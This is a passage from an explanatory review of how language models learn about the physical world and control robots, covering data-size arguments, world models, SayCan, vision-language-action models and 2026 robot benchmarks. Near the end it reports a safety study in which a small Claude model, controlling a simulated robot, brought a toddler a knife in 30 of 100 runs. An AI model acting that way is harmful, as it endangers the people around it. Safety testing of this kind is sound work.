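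| Blocksworld, 5 to 12 blocks | 13.0% | 16.6% |

Pictures helped most consistently with locating objects, following routes and planning moves. They made little difference to the largest model's physical common sense for most of its training. In Blocksworld, the model trained with blanks often produced legal plans that were too short to reach the goal, while the one trained with pictures more often attempted a forbidden move, such as picking up a block with another on top. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that pictures helped the model organise the target arrangement, but not follow the rules.

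Pictures helped at five of the six model sizes, but by only about 1.2 points at the two sizes below the largest. Each model was trained only once. Increasing the model's size did much more, raising the average score from 15% to 40% without any pictures.

Tong and colleagues ran a larger comparison, training models on 520 billion tokens of text, either alone or with an equal number of picture and video tokens. Adding video without words left the prediction of web text unchanged or slightly better, while adding captioned pictures made it slightly worse. They suspect the captions caused this because their language differs from ordinary text, and they found that captions less like web text did more harm. On a separate collection of notes, every mixture did somewhat worse than text alone.

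*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with versions that had further training on pictures. Both answered text-only questions that depend on categories, such as whether a scene with a lemon contains any fruit. The versions trained on pictures often did better, but their knowledge of which things belong to which category had hardly changed, so the training had mainly improved how they used it.

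A model that has learned from pictures may not use that knowledge when a problem comes in words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) studies models such as Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral, whose developers attached a vision network to a finished language model and trained the two together. It concludes that, on tasks these models solve better from a picture than from a description, they fail to use their visual representations when given the description. According to its title, further training in which a model learns from its own output can help. Pictures may therefore improve language so little partly because developers usually add them late, and because training doesn't reward a model for drawing on them when it processes text.

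### A four-year-old's share of the data

LeCun argues that text could never be enough, because there is too little information in it. In 2026 he estimated the text used to train a large language model at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or 60 to 90 terabytes at about three bytes per token. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres leading to the brain, and LeCun puts the flow at one byte per second per fibre. Two eyes therefore deliver two megabytes a second:

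16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that at a Paris conference in July, LeCun concluded that a small child has already received as much data as the largest language models. His estimate for the eyes is reasonable. Xie and Alanwar cite a calculation, based on recordings of guinea pig retinas, that the human retina sends about 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) a second. They also cite an older version of the comparison, in which LeCun estimated that the child had received fifty times as much data as the largest text collections. Since then, his estimate for the child has fallen by a factor of about ten, and the text collections have grown.

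Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By this count, one second of looking at a lemon on a table equals about 670,000 tokens of text, or several novels, and the next second adds as much again even if nothing moves. Text is repetitive too, but far less so than successive views of an unchanging room.

Text is also already condensed. The sentence "Glass breaks when it hits a hard floor" summarises many people's hours of observation in fewer than fifty bytes. It lacks the details of any particular fall, so it can't replace video for every purpose, but it counts for almost nothing when text and video are compared by bytes.

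Blind children are a further difficulty for the argument, because they receive none of the 115 terabytes and still learn language. Xie and Alanwar cite rough estimates from the 1980s of a million bits a second for touch and a hundred thousand for hearing. At those rates, a blind four-year-old has received about 8 terabytes through those senses. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap 1* argues that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people and count the pictures that leading models train on as well as the text.

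LeCun could reply that he is talking about understanding the physical world, not language, and that blind children explore the world by touching and moving. But he would then be giving up the comparison of quantities, since the kind of data would matter more than the number of bytes. The amount of video doesn't explain the difference either. According to Chatellier's *Data-hungry World Models* (2026), published by the French data protection authority, V-JEPA 2 needed over a million hours of video. That is more than sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

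Children learn language from far fewer words than models do, which is better evidence that text-only learning lacks something. By the age of 20, a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words, which Xie and Alanwar estimate is a thousandth to a hundred-thousandth of a large language model's training text. Perception could be one reason, which would fit Zhuang and colleagues' finding that pictures help when text is scarce. But children also have attentive adults around them and brains that evolved to learn language, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

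### World models

LeCun's alternative is to train a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. An accurate world model lets a system plan by predicting the results of possible actions and choosing the ones that lead to its goal. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he describes current AI systems as "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and says almost none of them can predict the outcome of their actions. That is too strong. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, practised with a robot in a simulation it had built itself, which requires some ability to predict what actions do.

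Other developers use the term "world model" differently. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, called it one of the most "overloaded terms in AI", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). She describes world models as learning the structure of space and time, including how objects respond to force. Her company's first product, Marble, turns text, pictures or video into three-dimensional scenes. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates surroundings that a user can move through in real time. Realistic scenes are weak evidence of physical understanding, since a generator can fill in whatever looks plausible. CNIL's *From language models to world models* notes that earlier game-like systems such as Genie 2 could sustain a world for only a minute or two.

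There is some evidence that some video models predict more than appearance. LeCun says that V-JEPA models can recognise physically impossible events in a video. A model that predicts hidden parts of a video can do this by comparing its prediction with what follows. If a ball rolls behind a box and is gone when someone lifts the box away, the prediction and the video will differ sharply.

Tong and colleagues tested planning directly. Their model received four views from a moving robot's camera and a text instruction giving the distance and turn of the next move, and predicted the next view. To plan a route to a place shown in a photograph, a search program tried sets of 120 action sequences, each eight steps long, and adjusted them towards those whose predicted final view looked most like the photograph. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of ordinary video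 planned more accurately than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. In another test, with the total training data fixed at 200 billion tokens, raising the share of navigation data above 1% brought almost no further improvement. Most of the ability therefore came from general video and text.

This kind of training ties words for actions to the consequences of those actions, which captions rarely cover. For example, the model learns how the view changes after an instruction to turn left. Tong and colleagues also show it responding to commands it had not seen in training, such as "get out of the shadow!", but only in selected examples.

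A model that leaves out unpredictable detail can lose detail its task requires. According to a summary on the website of the Canadian research institute Mila, researchers trained DexWM, a world model for skilled hand movements, on more than 900 hours of video of people and robots. Predicting visual features alone was not enough for fine control, so they added a second loss that penalised errors in the hand's position.

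## Using language models to direct robots

A robot's motors need numbers, such as how far to turn each joint, while a language model produces tokens. Engineers connect the two by having the model choose among skills the robot already has, write code that moves the robot, or generate the movement commands itself. The language model does much more of the work in some of these methods than in others, and how capable it looks can depend on which method is used.

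### Choosing among ready-made skills

In April 2022, Google researchers released SayCan, a system in which a language model planned for a robot. The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a description in words, such as "fetch the sponge", and a program that carried it out. When someone made a request, SayCan gave every skill a score:

score = (language model's probability for the description) × (estimated chance that the skill succeeds here)

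The robot then carried out the skill with the highest score. Suppose someone says "I've spilled my drink". With invented numbers, two of the scores might be:

| Skill | Language model's probability | Estimated chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the sponge | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Fetch the vacuum cleaner | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

On its own, the language model would send the robot for the vacuum cleaner, since people often write about cleaning up with one. But the vacuum cleaner is in a cupboard that the robot can't open, so the estimated chance of fetching it is tiny and the system chooses the sponge instead.

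The language model's probability is the ordinary next-token probability of the words "fetch the sponge" after the request. SayCan's language model had learned from text alone and received no picture of the room, so it would give "fetch the sponge" a probability of 0.4 even in a house without a sponge. A separate network estimated the chance of success from the robot's camera image, after learning from many attempts which ones worked. This network did not receive the request, so its estimate for fetching the sponge would be 0.9 whatever the person had asked for.

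Once the robot has the sponge, SayCan adds that step to the text and scores every skill again. "Wipe the table" is now a likely continuation, because lists that begin with fetching a sponge usually go on that way. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, adds that a language model's general knowledge would include the fact that a placemat makes a poor rag. Williams also reports that carrying out steps like "pick up a rag" held robots back more than planning did. SayCan could only rank the skills it had, so a robot without a program for wringing out a sponge couldn't wring one out, even if the language model rated that step as likely.

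### Writing code that moves the robot

In *Code as Policies* (2023), Jacky Liang and colleagues had a language model write a short program for each request. For "pick up the lemon", it might write:

```
lemon = find("lemon")
move_gripper(above=lemon)
move_gripper(to=lemon)
close_gripper()
```

Engineers supply the functions. `find` searches the camera image and returns the lemon's coordinates. `move_gripper` passes a target position to a controller, which works out the joint angles that put the gripper there, a calculation called inverse kinematics. The language model doesn't deal with the joints, but it can combine the functions in ways nobody listed in advance. It could add a loop that picks up every lemon in a bowl, or subtract ten centimetres from a coordinate to put the lemon to the left of the fish. Pretraining text contains a vast number of programs, so this method relies on a skill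 that language models learn well from text.

Recent general-purpose models can work without `find` because they process images themselves. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can choose the gripper's next position from a camera picture. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) that the model put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. Inverse kinematics still calculated the joint angles.

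A language model can also write a program that controls the robot directly, reading its sensors many times a second and setting its motors. The program then runs without waiting for the model.

Phillip Isola, one of the researchers who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, compares a language model that uses a robot in these ways to a puppeteer. In *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026), he treats the robot as one more tool, like a calculator or a web browser. He writes that people objected to giving such models full control because the models responded too slowly, reasoned poorly about space and lacked a strong grasp of cause and effect. He thinks these limits are "starting to melt away" and notes that the models now work with more than language.

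### Models that output movements

A vision-language-action model takes in a camera image and an instruction and outputs the robot's movement. In 2023 Google researchers built the first one, RT-2, by taking a language model that could already process images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. It output a series of numbers for the gripper's position and rotation.

RT-2 output these numbers as tokens. Its developers divided the range of each kind of movement into 256 steps and gave each step a token, so training on a demonstration became next-token prediction. After a picture of a table and the words "pick up the lemon", the correct next tokens encoded a small movement towards the lemon. The largest version had 55 billion weights and ran on four AI chips outside the robot. Williams reports that this version could issue only one to three commands a second, which is too slow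 for many tasks.

*CogACT2* (2026) reviews the systems that followed. They still adapt pretrained vision-language models, and differ mainly in how they produce actions. Some use a separate network, called an action expert, which refines random numbers into a smooth series of movements instead of predicting each number in an action as a token. Some researchers keep the vision-language model's weights fixed and train only the action expert, while CogACT2 trains both together. Other developers start from a model that generates video, which is closer to the world models of the previous section.

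### Robots with and without pretraining

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, measured how much a robot gains from a pretrained model. They trained two versions on the same robot movements, one starting from the 4-billion-weight Qwen3-VL and the other from the same network with random weights. The table shows how often each succeeded in simulation, averaged over three runs.

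| Simulated tasks | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ten long tabletop tasks with one arm | 66.6% | 92.4% |
| Four tasks that imitate a real robot arm's set-up | 19.4% | 45.8% |
| 24 household tasks with a humanoid's arms and hands | 20.3% | 49.5% |

These experiments used a small network to turn the model's internal numbers into movements. With a larger network, pretraining still added 21 to 24 percentage points on each set of tasks.

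It is unclear how much of the improvement came from language, since Qwen3-VL's pretraining also taught it to recognise objects in pictures. Better answers to questions about robot tasks didn't reliably help. Lin and colleagues trained the pretrained model further on questions about planning, such as the order of steps in a task. Its success rate rose by 2.8 points on the long tabletop tasks but fell by 8 points on the four tasks that imitate a real robot.

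Two other studies examine the role of words more directly. *RynnVLA-001* (2025) found that a version that started from random weights couldn't connect instructions to meaningful movements at all, although it was tested only five times per task and setting. A version that started from Chameleon, Meta's model of text and images, did better. *LA4VLA* (2026) hid the camera images during pretraining, so the model had to predict the robot's movements from the instruction and the robot's state. After the same final training, this model did better than both a model without pretraining and one pretrained with the images.

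The *LA4VLA* result suggests that the link between an instruction and the general shape of a movement is worth learning separately. For example, "pour" involves tilting whatever the kitchen looks like. But the data included the movements, so the result doesn't show that ordinary text would have taught the link. A cleaner test would give two robots the same vision network and movement training, but pretrain the language network of only one, using text alone.

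### One model, several sets of controls

In *Claude plays robotics*, a set of tests that Anthropic published in July, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave twelve general-purpose models different ways of controlling the same kinds of robot. The tests covered a robot arm doing simulated kitchen tasks such as "put the plate on the stove", a simulated humanoid, and a four-legged robot both in simulation and in an office.

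| What the language model did | Result |
|---|---|
| Chose each movement of the arm's gripper | Best model completed 5.5% of tasks |
| The same, with a cursor that reported the object and distance at any point in the image | That model rose from 6% to 32% on a subset of ten tasks |
| Approved or changed the movements that a vision-language-action model proposed | Far better than choosing movements unaided, but worse than the vision-language-action model alone |
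| Tried to get a collapsed humanoid to stand, by setting its motors, writing code or training a controller | No success |
| Steered the four-legged robot through a ready-made walking program | Best model scored 54 out of 100 over eleven navigation tasks |

The models' slowness doesn't explain the robots' failures to stand and balance. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, and the models managed fewer than one every two seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulated physics while each model worked out its next command. Most models still did badly when they chose motor forces directly. Several did much better when they wrote a program instead, and the best program kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, the full length of the test.

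Some of the successes could be due to the models' familiarity with the tasks from pretraining text. Berman and colleagues point out that standard exercises such as balancing a pendulum appear often in that text, so they invented a game in which the player keeps a ball in the air with pinball flippers. Every model played poorly when it chose each movement directly, though some wrote programs that played better.

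Having a language model supervise a vision-language-action robot model makes it possible to separate good judgement from good movement. On familiar kitchen tasks, Claude Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode the robot model's proposals too often. On three new tasks that the robot model never completed alone, overriding helped, and Mythos Preview was the only supervisor that completed a significant share. Each model had 36 attempts at these tasks, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

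Berman and colleagues also replaced the camera image with a written description from whichever of their models was best at answering questions about images. Older Claude models did better with the description than with the image, while newer ones did slightly worse. The older models were apparently bad at reading positions from an image, and the newer ones could use details in the image that the description left out.

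All the models lacked a sense of where they were more than anything else. A compass reading helped all but one of them steer the four-legged robot more than any additional picture did. The exception gained more from a view of the robot from behind. In the office, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small bin ahead but judged that it was out of the way because it was to the left of a mark in the centre of the image. The robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. None of the models completed a lap of the office corridors.

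Language models have done much better on tasks that mostly involve working with software. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone on robot dog tasks that teams of Anthropic employees had completed in August 2025, and was about 20 times faster than the fastest team. One early obstacle in 2025 was working out how to connect to the robot, which depends on technical documentation rather than physical skill.

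### Results from autumn 2026

Newer models have changed some of these results considerably. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

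Success varied widely between tasks. Astra succeeded in every attempt to play a given melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus, and fit a part onto a cart on a conveyor. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack. No attempt at the laundry task ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

The models worked in programs that let them write and run code, which Artificial Analysis describes as "directly controlling a humanoid". That phrase could mean either that a model wrote its own balance controller or that it sent walking commands to a controller somebody else built. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. If a ready-made controller kept the robot balanced, this is evidence that the models can find a route, but not that they can make a humanoid walk.

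Results on physical robots have also improved. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done. Models had already made 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task without success.

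Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks in one ranking. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system completes 43% of tasks at least 80% of the time, up from 25% of tasks three months earlier. Most tasks on real robots are still unsolved, and the robots are slow.

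Specialised models are further along in factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model so far. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, while another model, Gemini Robotics ER, monitored the overall job.

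Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the 96% covers, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robot worked, so it isn't clear how close the robot is to doing the job. According to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of post-training had markedly improved the model. The robot therefore relied on task-specific training as well as general pretraining. Cardenas also said that performance dropped only slightly on the real production line.

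### Plans from text, movements from elsewhere?

These results could mean that planning carries over from text to robots but fine motor control doesn't. Text contains many plans, in recipes, manuals and instructions for cleaning up spills, but very little about how to adjust a grip on a wet lemon. The language models that rated how strongly words relate to the senses and the body also did worst on the body ratings.

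Much of the robot evidence fits this reading. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did worse when it had to set joint angles than when it gave positions for the gripper. People write about movements such as "ten centimetres to the left", but not about the angles of the seven joints that produce them. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team at the robotics company Galbot reports that the same model struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand when it had to control an object within the hand. The model had the highest success rate, 92%, in the team's comparison on following spoken-style directions through a building.

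Results were similarly divided in RoboColiseum, a simulated contest. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading general-purpose models scored far higher than specialised robot models on following instructions and understanding space. All four did worse than a specialised model called Paimon on tasks such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

The improvement since the summer is the main evidence against the division. Playground's ranking showed no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, and then the leading system's odds rose 21-fold in three months. The joint research team found that GPT-6 Astra approached a perfect score on tests from LIBERO, the family of kitchen tasks on which Berman and colleagues' best unaided model scored 5.5%. The versions of the tests differed, and GPT-6 Astra had studied demonstrations beforehand,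 so not all of the difference is due to a better model.

When the same team allowed GPT-6 Astra ten times the usual number of steps on RoboDojo, a set of tabletop tasks, its success roughly tripled, with the largest gains on tasks that required precision. The model often detected that a movement had failed and tried something else. A system that moves clumsily may therefore manage some fine control if it can detect its mistakes and try again. Retrying doesn't help when the first mistake does permanent damage, such as breaking an egg. On real robots, the team found that safety limits, mechanical limits and the need to act in time prevented the model from using extra steps to improve its success.

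This progress is evidence against the claim that general-purpose models can't learn fine control, but it shows little about what they learned from text. GPT-6 Astra also learned from images, and its post-training may have included tasks in simulated spaces. It gained some of its skill during the test, too. Before each set of tasks, the joint research team let it study recordings of successful robot attempts and write down movements, advice and small programs to use later. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, these notes raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. Pretraining on text probably helped it write useful notes, but the movements in them came from the recordings.

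Planning also carries over less cleanly than the division suggests. The joint research team saw GPT-6 Astra leave a refrigerator open because it had lost track of its earlier actions. In RoboColiseum, a model recognised a cooking pot but grasped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the researchers added an instruction to hold the pot by its handles, the robot picked it up with both hands. The model was already capable of the movement, and advice to hold a pot by its handles is easy to find in text, but the model didn't apply that advice until the researchers included it in the instructions.

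Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. With the robot, they often misread their surroundings, and one of the smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The situations were designed to provoke failures, so this figure doesn't estimate how often it would happen in a home. A model that would refuse a dangerous request in writing may still carry it out with a robot if it doesn't recognise what it is holding or who is in front of it.

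It may be better to distinguish tasks that a model can express as words, code or positions and check at its own pace, including movements such as placing a block, from tasks that need continuous feedback, such as catching a slipping lemon. Galbot's researchers had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated humanoid for 30 seconds of movement, which took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The simulated robot had to be frozen between commands. Faster models would shorten these delays, but Berman and colleagues' paused simulations show that speed isn't the only obstacle.

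A language model can also train a small network that controls a robot quickly. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had four hours to train such a network to move a legged robot. They wrote the program that rewarded good movements, and the network then improved through trial and error in a simulator. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the most capable networks. A model can learn how to write a reward program from text, since researchers publish their methods and code. The network learns to balance from the simulated robot's attempts, much as SayCan's estimates of success came from a robot's attempts at its skills.
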